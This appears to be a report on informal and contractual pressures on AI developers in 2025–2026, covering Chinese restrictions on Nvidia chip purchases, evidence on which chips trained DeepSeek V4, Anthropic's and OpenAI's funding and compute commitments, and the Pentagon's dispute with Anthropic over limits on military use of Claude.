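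In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia designed for China.

The H200 was much more tempting to buyers than the H20, with about six times the performance. By January 2026 Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s, nearly three times as many as Nvidia had in stock. On 7 January The Information reported that Beijing had told companies to pause their purchases while it considered requiring buyers to take a share of domestic chips as well. A day later Bloomberg reported that approval could come within the quarter. At the meetings of 13 January, officials limited purchases to special cases, such as university research.

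Officials relaxed this position in July. They told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some H200s if they stated how many they wanted and why, and the total might stay below 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) thought Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" without giving up on self-sufficiency. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August under case-by-case import licences, a formal instrument for a policy that China had introduced through meetings. James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reports that each company could buy up to about 100,000 chips under its US licence but had to keep most of them outside mainland China.

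### How US export controls differ

US export controls affect the same purchases, but they are formal rules. The US Department of Commerce published its H200 rule on 15 January 2026, two days after the meetings in China. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the rule's conditions, including independent testing in the United States, checks on buyers, and a cap on shipments to China at half the quantity sold to American customers. Because these conditions were published, Nvidia could lobby to change them and work out in advance whether an order met them.

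| Chip | US export rule | Chinese position |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | Ban in April 2025, then licences in August 2025 for 15 per cent of revenue | Warnings by mid-August 2025, which in effect blocked sales |
| RTX Pro 6000D | Nvidia designed it to stay within the limits | An instruction in September 2025 to stop tests and orders |
| H200 | Case-by-case licences from January 2026 | Special cases only from January 2026, limited purchases from July |

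An American chip reaches a Chinese data centre only if both the American and Chinese governments allow it, so dates help show which government caused a shortage. The American ban caused the H20 shortage of spring 2025. By about August 2025 the United States was granting licences again, and Chinese guidance was probably the main reason H20 sales stopped from then on.

By November 2026 around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, roughly a tenth of what their US licences reportedly allowed. On 16 November the Trump administration moved to limit chip exports to foreign data centres that plan to give Chinese companies remote access. The next day Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia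 stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Chinese guidance may have contributed by making sales unreliable, but Nvidia was also under growing scrutiny in Washington.

Nvidia's withdrawal supports one argument for the Chinese policy. A developer that relies on American chips can lose its supply whenever Washington or Nvidia changes its policy, but it has an alternative if it has already adapted its models to Huawei's chips. However, developers had to accept less computing power while they adapted.

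### The chips behind DeepSeek V4

According to *DeepSeek made its upcoming 4.0 model available for performance testing*, DeepSeek departed from normal practice by giving early access to V4 to Chinese chipmakers but not to the American chip companies Nvidia and AMD. On launch day, Huawei announced that its Ascend chips were compatible with V4. Republic World's *US-China AI Race Heats Up As DeepSeek's V4 Lands With Huawei Chips* describes the models as "powered by" Huawei chips. This wording is ambiguous because a model can be trained on one company's chips and run on another's.

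The best evidence about training comes from the published model. In Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, published on 12 November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, looked for traces of the random numbers that fill a model before training starts. Training leaves some of these numbers almost unchanged. Nvidia chips divide the work of generating them among their processor cores, so the pattern depends on how many cores a chip has. Older Hopper chips, which include the H20 and H200, have a different number of cores from the newer Blackwell chips, which the United States has not approved for sale to China.

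DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of starting seed and chip layout. Both versions of DeepSeek's V4 matched Blackwell, while its V3 from 2024 matched Hopper. The method also correctly identified the hardware for 24 models whose developers had disclosed it. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* reports that DePue repeated the process for the smaller V4 model on a real Blackwell chip and reproduced 461 of 469 selected rows of numbers, which an older Nvidia chip could not do.

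The match is strong evidence that DeepSeek started training V4 on Blackwell chips. It does not prove that the rest of the training used them, though moving a run of that size from Nvidia's software to Huawei's would have been a lot of work for no obvious benefit. Independent checks are still limited, and two days after publication the public data did not include the larger V4 model. The analysis also cannot show where the chips were. Earlier reports alleged that DeepSeek had used smuggled Blackwell chips, an allegation Nvidia called "far-fetched". Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* says that renting such chips abroad appeared to be legal at the time.

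A Huawei-led team later used Ascend chips for post-training, which refines a model after pretraining. In June 2026 the Shenzhen government said that the team had post-trained the larger V4 model on a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910C chips, according to James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, reports that Chinese chipmakers were succeeding at inference but still struggling with training. The Shenzhen project shows that Ascend chips can handle more than inference, but it provides little evidence of how DeepSeek originally made V4.

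DeepSeek probably pretrained V4 on Nvidia chips and adapted it to run on Huawei's as well. If so, official guidance changed how DeepSeek serves its models and some of its engineering work, but not which chips it used for most of its training. That could change with V5. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) relays a Chinese newspaper's 3 November report of the plan, which was based on industry sources. DeepSeek's experience with R2 is a reason to wait for a finished model before believing the report.

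### Effects on training speed and safety

The guidance redirected compute and probably slowed training. DeepSeek spent time on runs that failed, and larger companies went without most of the H200s they wanted. The size of the slowdown is unknown. *DeepSeek-V4* puts the model's reasoning about three to six months behind the leading models, but American export controls, money and research skill also affect that gap.

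Slower training can reduce risk by delaying more capable models, which gives researchers and governments more time to prepare. It could also increase risk if a developer that has fallen months behind its rivals cuts its testing short to catch up. Chinese officials were trying to build up a domestic chip industry, and in the reported guidance they did not ask any developer to test a model more carefully or to hold one back.

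None of the accounts of DeepSeek's chip problems shows any effect on safety testing, good or bad. The table of contents of *DeepSeek-V4* lists evaluations of coding, search, office work and Chinese writing, but no section on safety. DeepSeek may have done safety tests without giving them a section, and no evidence links the omission to its choice of chips.

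## Conditional funding and compute contracts

DeepSeek had trouble getting the chips it wanted. OpenAI and Anthropic can buy almost any chip on the market but need enormous sums to pay for them. They have taken money from investors who pay in instalments and have signed contracts that commit them to years of large compute bills.

These contracts are legally binding, but none of their reported terms require a developer to train or release a model. If Anthropic failed to pay Google for computing, Google could sue for the money but could not ask a court to make Anthropic launch the next version of its Claude AI models. Developers are under pressure because they have to earn enough to pay, which is easier with better models to sell.

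An investor's condition fits the definition of informal pressure more closely than a compute supplier's contract does. The investor offers money in return for a change that no law requires. A supplier may not care what its customer trains, as long as the customer pays. But if the customer needs more time to pay, the supplier can ask for something in exchange.

### OpenAI's instalments

On 31 March 2025 OpenAI announced a $40 billion investment led by SoftBank. The company would receive $10 billion at first and the other $30 billion around the end of the year. SoftBank could cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI did not complete its restructuring by 31 December. OpenAI met the deadline, and SoftBank paid the last $22.5 billion of its own share in December.

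Half of the money therefore depended on a decision about OpenAI's legal form. SoftBank's condition probably affected the timing more than the decision, because OpenAI had announced its plan to restructure three months before the SoftBank deal. Investors in its previous round, in October 2024, could also ask for their money back if it did not convert within two years. SoftBank's condition did not directly concern any model, although the money paid for compute.

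In a letter of intent published on 22 September 2025, Nvidia said it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. A gigawatt measures the electrical power a data centre can draw. On average, OpenAI would get $10 billion per gigawatt. A month earlier, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had told investors that a gigawatt of AI computing costs $50 billion to $60 billion to build, of which about $35 billion goes to Nvidia. Nvidia's investment would therefore have covered a sixth to a fifth of the cost, and OpenAI and its partners would have had to find the rest elsewhere.

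The letter did not bind either company, and Nvidia warned its shareholders that November that a final agreement might never follow. In February 2026 Nvidia instead agreed to put $30 billion into OpenAI's next funding round. Huang said in March that a $100 billion investment would probably not happen. OpenAI had its own reasons to want 10 gigawatts of computing, so it is hard to say whether the offer changed the company's plans in the five months it was open.

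Amazon promised OpenAI $50 billion in the same February round. It would pay $15 billion at first and $35 billion once OpenAI met conditions that the two companies did not publish. The Information reported that the conditions included a stock market listing or achieving AGI. OpenAI had not listed by November 2026, when it was seeking $30 billion in a private round. *Anthropic eyes $1.4 trillion IPO valuation* describes that round as probably OpenAI's last before a possible listing in early 2027.

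If The Information correctly reported that reaching AGI would satisfy Amazon's condition, the condition gave OpenAI the same kind of incentive that OpenAI's April 2026 agreement with Microsoft later removed. But a public listing would release the same money with much less dispute over whether OpenAI had met the condition, so the AGI option may have little practical effect.

### Anthropic's commitments

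Anthropic filed a public prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026, ahead of its initial public offering. Published totals for its compute commitments range from $417 billion to $900.9 billion, mainly because they cover different dates and contracts.

CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (2026) carries a 29 September Reuters report that used a confidential draft. The report's $518 billion total covers Anthropic's deals with Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Broadcom, xAI and the chipmaker AMD, but excludes contracts worth up to about $86 billion with two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda. The October prospectus left the overall total blank, and journalists' figures varied widely. Fortune put the agreements at $417 billion, excluding capacity reserved for 2028 to 2031, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up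 to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026). MarketWatch's figure went as high as $807 billion, which IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cautions mixes firm commitments with possible spending.

On 2 November, Anthropic reported its own total of $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, almost all for compute and infrastructure, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that an amendment on 10 November raised the total to $900.9 billion, with payments running to 2045.

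About $213.8 billion of the 2 November total depended on conditions such as financing and regulatory approval, or came from contracts with termination rights, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). The total leaves out $125 billion to $150 billion of Google's chips and more than $20 billion of AMD hardware. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026) attributes the omission to the lack of a fixed dollar commitment in those deals.

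Anthropic also enlarged some contracts between the September draft and the public filings. The exit terms below come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is now a subsidiary of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX.

| Supplier | September draft | Public filings, by 2 November | Term | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
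| Broadcom | $161.2 billion | $161.2 billion | Five-year leases | Only on default |
| Google | At least $111.1 billion | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $84.5 billion | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, after initial periods ending in January and March 2027 |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
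| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | After a serious breach by Microsoft, or for capacity it fails to deliver |

The contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are take-or-pay commitments. Over the life of such a contract, the developer pays

payment = max(*M*, *U*)

where *M* is the agreed minimum and *U* is the price of the capacity it uses. Suppose the minimum is $10 billion and the developer uses $7 billion worth. It still pays $10 billion, and it could use another $3 billion worth at no extra charge. A take-or-pay contract therefore gives a developer a strong reason to keep its chips busy. But the developer chooses the work, and safety research on those chips costs it no more than training a larger model.

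### What Anthropic has to earn

Anthropic usually books compute 12 to 18 months ahead, so it has to guess how much its customers will want. If a new model is late and sales fall short, Anthropic still has to pay for the compute on schedule.

Of Anthropic's $900.9 billion in compute commitments, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to 30 September 2027. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or $67.8 billion at an annual rate, so a year's revenue at that rate would not quite cover the first year's commitments, even before staff costs. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of the total by the end of 2030. From October 2027, that means an average of about $117 billion a year, 73 per cent more than its annualised third-quarter revenue.

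Anthropic's revenue grew by 47 per cent in that quarter, and two more quarters at the same rate would take it past $117 billion a year. The company can afford its commitments if revenue keeps growing quickly, but they would become dangerous if that growth stopped. Jay Goldberg of Seaport Research Partners, quoted by Infobae, expected Anthropic to return to profit for a quarter or two and then make losses again.

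Anthropic can increase its revenue without a more capable model by cutting prices to attract customers or making an existing model cheaper to run. It has already done some of this. Tom's Hardware reports that its Opus 5.5 model cut the cost of a task by about 40 per cent compared with Opus 5. But customers can leave for a rival's better model, so a company with large bills has a reason to keep up. Nothing published from the prospectus shows that a supplier asked Anthropic to hurry a launch.

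### What a six-week delay costs

The SpaceXAI contracts make it possible to put a price on time. Hindustan Times (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that it would pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI had delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December 2026. Six weeks would therefore cost

$3.1 billion × 12 ÷ 52 × 6 ≈ $4.3 billion

Anthropic owes the $4.3 billion whether it trains or not, so the money is not a cost of delaying a training run by six weeks. Cancelling wouldn't save it either, because Anthropic has to give 90 days' notice even after the initial periods end.

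The chips can also be used to serve customers during the delay, since Anthropic treats its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". Customers would probably use the extra capacity, because demand had exceeded Anthropic's supply of compute. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than its long contracts. It also had plenty of compute it could move to customers, since at least 66 per cent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use.

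A better estimate is

cost of delay = *N* − *S*

where *N* is the extra income that the new model would have earned in the lost weeks, and *S* is the extra income from serving customers on the chips that the delay frees. Suppose *N* is $4 billion and *S* is $2.5 billion. The delay then costs $1.5 billion. If Anthropic has to take the same chips back from customers when training finally starts, part of *S* is only income that came earlier, and the cost could approach $4 billion. The $4.3 billion fee appears in neither calculation. These figures are invented, and Anthropic has not published what it needs to estimate the real ones, such as how it divides compute between training and serving.

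If Anthropic holds back a trained model for more testing, the chips that trained it are still free for other work, so the delay costs roughly *N* plus whatever compute the tests use.

The fee matters much more if demand is weak, because idle chips bring in nothing while each month's payment reduces the company's cash. A developer in that position might launch a model earlier than it would like because it needs the income to stay solvent. The same contract could exert almost no pressure when demand is strong.

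### Circular financing

In circular financing, a supplier invests in its own customer, which spends much of the money on the supplier's products. In November 2025, for example, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. In April 2026, Amazon invested $5 billion in Anthropic and offered up to $20 billion more if it reached certain milestones. That month, Anthropic also agreed to buy at least $110 billion of computing from Amazon, more than four times the investment of up to $25 billion.

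OpenAI has made similar arrangements. Observer's *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI’s Chip Alliances* (2025) mentions OpenAI's deals for six gigawatts of computing with AMD and ten with Nvidia. Instead of taking shares in OpenAI, AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for almost nothing as OpenAI installed AMD's chips and AMD's share price rose.

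The supplier gains from the developer's growth because it sells more chips or computing and its stake becomes more valuable. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, notes that Amazon reported a gain of $12.3 billion in a single quarter, mainly from its Anthropic shares. When Anthropic listed in November 2026, Amazon's and Google's stakes were each worth more than $100 billion. The developer also gains, because it gets computing that it could not yet afford from its own income. Its founders and employees become richer on paper as each funding round raises the company's value.

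Critics compare these arrangements to the dot-com bubble of the late 1990s, when technology companies also depended on one another's spending. Stephanie Aliaga, a strategist at JPMorgan Chase, replied in October 2025 that AI companies have more capital and clearer ways to make money. She conceded that the worry was reasonable, because nobody knows how long the chips will remain useful. A supplier that also invests in a developer has more reason than an ordinary lender to want growth, because a slowdown would reduce both its sales and the value of its stake.

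Broadcom's financing of Anthropic contains the most explicit incentive to grow. Under a March 2026 deal, Anthropic may pay some of its lease bills by issuing Broadcom up to $42 billion of convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026), which summarises a Fortune article, gives the interest rate as 9 per cent, rising to 13 per cent if Anthropic misses the contract's revenue conditions. On the full $42 billion, the increase would be $1.68 billion a year. After a miss, Broadcom could also convert the notes into shares at 85 per cent of the market price, getting about $118 of shares for every $100 it was owed.

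The contract penalizes Anthropic for slow growth, but Anthropic could avoid most of the penalty by paying its leases in cash. The summary omits the revenue figures Anthropic must meet, so it is impossible to judge how close the company is to missing them.

Broadcom also bears some of the risk that Anthropic defaults. In October 2026 a group of financial firms including Bank of America and Blackstone agreed to fund a new company that will buy $63 billion of Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying and the equipment sells for less than 72.5 per cent of the outstanding debt, Broadcom will pay the difference. For example, if Anthropic defaulted with $50 billion outstanding and the equipment sold for $30 billion, Broadcom would pay $6.25 billion and the lenders would lose the remaining $13.75 billion. Broadcom therefore wants Anthropic to stay solvent, which could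 make it patient about a late payment but uneasy about a long pause in new models.

Most suppliers can't press Anthropic through shareholder votes. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that its strategic business partners are the main holders of a class of non-voting shares. In the draft prospectus, Anthropic acknowledged that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are at once its investors, customers, suppliers, distributors and competitors, and that their incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own. These companies could still influence Anthropic through prices, new capacity or further investment.

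### How cash and long contracts can protect a developer

Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz writes in his newsletter, thezvi, that the company had raised $141.1 billion in total by the end of June and still held $131.7 billion.

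In November the company received about $79.4 billion from its IPO and another $26 billion from a private sale of shares to AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC. Together with the September balance, that makes roughly $237 billion before fees and spending since September. The company can therefore afford to hold back a model for six weeks. Even if the delay cost the full $4 billion in the invented example, that would be less than 2 per cent of the total.

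Dario Amodei made this argument himself on the day of the listing. According to the Hindustan Times article *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, he promised to take as long as necessary over training and deployment and said, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." He added that the company's improved finances only strengthened that resolve. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the figures support his claim over the short term.

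They also give him some support over several years. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at $67.8 billion a year until the end of 2030, it would take in about $288 billion over those four and a quarter years, about $163 billion less than its compute commitments of $451.6 billion. Partner fees and marketing used about 19 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, and at that rate they would add $55 billion to the gap. Anthropic could cover both from its $237 billion and have about $19 billion left for wages and everything else, so the money would probably last for most of the period.

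This estimate is crude. It assumes that Anthropic would sign no new contracts and, optimistically, that customers would keep paying the same amount for ageing models while rivals released better ones. But Anthropic could leave the SpaceXAI agreements early, and some of its conditional commitments may never take effect. About $449 billion of the total falls after 2030, and cash held today will not cover that. Ample cash protects a developer against a delay of weeks or months, but a slowdown of several years would eventually require new money or smaller commitments.

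Receiving investment in instalments puts OpenAI in a weaker position than having all the money up front would, because an investor can withhold a payment if the developer has missed a condition but can't easily recover what it has already paid for shares. Amazon's milestone payments put Anthropic in a similar position, but Anthropic needed them much less after its IPO.

Long contracts can protect a developer's supply of chips too. Neither Anthropic nor Broadcom can cancel their leases unless the other defaults, so Broadcom can't threaten to move the equipment to a friendlier customer during a dispute. Companies that rent by the month lack this protection and may have to pay the current market price.

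The SpaceXAI agreements offer less security, because SpaceX can also end them on 90 days' notice after the initial periods. Musk runs SpaceX, and its chatbot Grok competes with Claude. In February 2026, three months before the first agreement, he called Claude "misanthropic and evil" in a post on X and told Anthropic to "Fix it", according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026). He had little leverage then because Anthropic was not yet his customer, but from 2027 he could back such a demand by threatening to withdraw the chips.

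Carrying out that threat would be expensive for SpaceX. An unnamed customer, which a source told Bloomberg was Anthropic, provided 34.5 per cent of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. SpaceX would have to replace payments of about $3.1 billion a month, and Anthropic would have three months to find other chips. That could be difficult, because compute was scarce enough in 2026 that Anthropic was already paying extra for short-term capacity.

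## The Pentagon, Anthropic's investors and limits on military use

In February 2026, the month Musk told Anthropic to "fix" Claude, the US Department of Defense demanded that the company let it use Claude for every lawful purpose. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had much more leverage over Anthropic than Musk did. Anthropic would not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human control.

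The Pentagon wanted permission to use Anthropic's models in ways the company considered unsafe, so the dispute was about how much risk a developer accepts. The Pentagon did not ask Anthropic to train or release anything sooner.

### From negotiation to ultimatum

Most of the documented history comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin issued on 27 August in a lawsuit Anthropic brought. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users were already looser than its commercial terms, allowing uses such as offensive cyber operations, but they had always contained the two bans. The bans were only promises in a contract, and Anthropic could not see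 what the military asked Claude or switch the model off.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two bans. This was a real concession, and Anthropic seems to have made it before anyone threatened the company.

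On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, instructed his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Six days later Amodei emailed Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon, a detailed proposal for keeping the two limits. Their emails stayed polite, but the public argument was sharper. That month Amodei published a long essay calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Hegseth said the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

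Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other federal agency. Or he might make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production for national defence.

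These threats were hard to reconcile, because the designation would imply that Anthropic was too dangerous to buy from, while using the Defense Production Act would imply that the government needed it. Hegseth had not yet used either formal power, so at this stage the threats were informal pressure.

Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February, saying that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. Anthropic also narrowed its general safety policy that month, but Lin's account of the negotiations does not connect that change to the refusal.

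### When the threat became a formal act

In a social media post on 27 February, shortly before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was unhelpful during that time. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

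Hegseth signed the threatened designation on 3 March, citing two statutes. This made it a formal act whose legal basis a court could examine.

The posts of 27 February are harder to classify. Several agencies obeyed Trump's post within hours. Lin ruled that Hegseth's ban on commerce with Anthropic was already a final decision that a court could review, although the government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorised it. She did not decide whether his instruction to designate the company was also final, which she considered a close call.

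Hegseth's ban also put informal pressure on Anthropic's customers. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon could enforce it by quietly giving no more work to contractors who disobeyed. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the government's actions. One partner replaced Claude with a rival's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with defence. Taken literally, the ban even covered Amazon, which supplied Claude to the military through its cloud and sold Anthropic much of its compute.

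Negotiations continued after the designation. On 4 March, one day after Hegseth signed it, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." This suggests that Michael still saw the dispute as a negotiation, although two days earlier he had described Anthropic as an unacceptable threat to national security.

### What Anthropic stood to lose

In the compliance condition, the contract is part of *b*, the favours a developer loses by refusing. *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff* (Mathews, 2026) cites a Bloomberg estimate that the contract was worth about 1 per cent of Anthropic's annual revenue. Spread over two years, the full $200 million would be closer to half a per cent of the $19 billion annual revenue rate that Anthropic had reached by early March. The Pentagon could not exert much pressure by threatening to withhold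 the contract, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

The designation threatened a far larger loss, *L*. Anthropic told the court that the full set of restrictions would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars" and its sales to defence contractors and related clients by 50 to 100 per cent. The company had reason to make these estimates high, but the government did not rebut them.

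Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic saw a 50 per cent chance of losing $3 billion. Then

*pL* + *b* = $1.5 billion + $0.2 billion = $1.7 billion

Anthropic would refuse only if giving up the two limits would cost it more than $1.7 billion. Even if the chance of the loss were 10 per cent, the expected loss (*pL*) would be $300 million, more than the entire contract.

The cost of complying, *c*, is hard to put in dollars. Anthropic said that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders had started it. Complying might also have driven away employees and customers who had chosen Anthropic for its caution. The company may also have discounted *L*. It said publicly that Hegseth had no authority to stop contractors from using Claude outside defence work, and it promised to challenge any designation in court.

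In the days after the refusal, Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's store and Anthropic reported record sign-ups. The company could hardly have counted on this when it refused. Its revenue also kept growing quickly through the summer, but Lin had suspended most of the measures on 26 March, so the growth does not show that the threat was empty.

The condition also assumes that complying would remove the danger. The government's lawyers later argued that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever its contract said, and Lin took this as an admission that accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have protected the company. If a developer might be punished either way, *p* should be the chance of retaliation after refusing minus the chance after complying. With chances of 50 and 30 per cent, for example, the threat in the invented case would be worth only $600 million. Hegseth's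 offer in February was probably sincere, though, since his department was still trying to reach an agreement in March.

### How the pressure reached investors

The designation also threatened Anthropic's investors. The company had recently raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion and was widely expected to list its shares. On 4 March, Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* reported that Amodei had discussed the dispute with Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive. Two venture capital firms, Lightspeed and Iconiq, had contacted Anthropic's executives and were talking to other investors about possible solutions.

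Some investors also lobbied people they knew in the Trump administration. A trade group whose members include Amazon, Nvidia and OpenAI wrote to the Pentagon that day with concerns about using such a designation in a procurement dispute. Its letter did not name Anthropic.

According to Reuters, the investors' talks focused on preventing a ban on Claude across all Pentagon contractors. Investors told Anthropic that they supported it and wanted it to find a solution. Some were frustrated that Amodei had antagonised officials, and one person briefed on the matter called it "an ego and diplomacy problem". But some also thought he could not be seen to give in, because that would alienate employees and customers.

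None of the published accounts describes an investor asking Amodei to drop either of Anthropic's bans. An investor who supported both could still ask him to be more polite, negotiate privately or find new wording to make peace with the Pentagon.

The six investors who spoke to Mathews disagreed about the company's position. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds respected the two limits but said America's adversaries were pursuing the same capabilities with far fewer constraints. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap said he "did not agree" with Anthropic. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital expected the dispute to help the company overall, and thought Amodei had done the right thing even if it did not. Tohme came closest to opposing the limits, but he was speaking to a journalist and may never have said so to Anthropic.

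Anthropic's largest backers said little in public. *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the subject came up when Amazon's Jassy met Hegseth, and that Jassy declined to take Anthropic's side. Amazon had billions invested in Anthropic but also did business with the Pentagon. The silence is weak evidence of what investors wanted, because one investor told Albergotti that speaking up might make matters worse, and another said that Anthropic had asked for silence.

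Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic's investors are not on the same page in Pentagon fight*, reported that on 5 March Amodei apologised for the tone of a leaked internal memo criticising the Pentagon and OpenAI, and said he still hoped for a resolution. The frustrated investors had wanted this, but any effect they had on his tone is inferred, because the leak was embarrassing enough to explain the apology and he had been negotiating all along. He kept both limits. Investors had little power to change that, because Anthropic already had their money and they could only threaten to stay out of future share sales.

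### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

On 27 February, the day of the posts by Trump and Hegseth, OpenAI reached an agreement to supply AI for classified work. Altman said the agreement also prohibited domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. He wrote that the Pentagon agreed with these principles and "reflects them in law and policy, and we put them into our agreement". Connie LaRossa, who works on national security policy at OpenAI, said the following week that "our red lines were the same as Anthropic's" and that OpenAI was trying to get the designation removed.

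Amodei disagreed in the memo for which he later apologised. He called the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on "safety theater", and described much of their messaging as lies. He was hardly neutral, since he was writing within hours of losing the Pentagon's business to a rival.

If the limits were identical, it is unclear why the Pentagon accepted them from OpenAI but punished Anthropic for them. The contracts may have differed in whether the limits depended on existing law and policy. A clause that forbids only what law and policy already forbid is compatible with Hegseth's instruction to allow any lawful use. An independent ban would still apply if the law had a gap or the policy changed. Altman's reference to "law and policy" fits the weaker kind of clause, but doesn't prove that OpenAI agreed to one.

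This difference mattered a great deal to Anthropic, which argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". For example, if the law lets an agency buy records of Americans' movements from data brokers, a clause tied to the law would let the agency use a model to combine millions of those records into profiles of individuals. An independent ban on mass surveillance would forbid this.

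The Pentagon may also have objected more to Anthropic's public criticism than to the limits, as Lin later concluded. If so, it could have treated two companies with the same limits differently.

OpenAI's limits could be stronger than Anthropic's in one respect. Anthropic relied on a contract that it could not enforce technically, so a working safety layer could provide more protection, even with weaker contract wording. The executives' public statements do not settle whose limits are stronger, because that depends on the contract's exact terms and how well the safety layer works.

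OpenAI's agreement also made it easier for the government to carry out its threat. The State Department switched from Anthropic to OpenAI within days. A threat to drop a supplier is more credible when a replacement is available, so *p* was probably higher than it would have been if OpenAI had refused the work.

### Who should decide on lawful military use

The Pentagon argues that voters choose the government that commands the military, while nobody elects Anthropic's executives. Congress and the courts already limit what the military may do, and defence officials told Albergotti that the two bans were unnecessary because those uses were already illegal. A supplier that adds its own restrictions gains some control over operations without being accountable for the results. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that Lin, in her ruling, gave too little weight to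 the uncertainty this creates when the military depends on the supplier. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

Michael told the court that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon should call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic probably meant this as a concession, but a commander under attack could not be expected to wait for a company to answer the phone.

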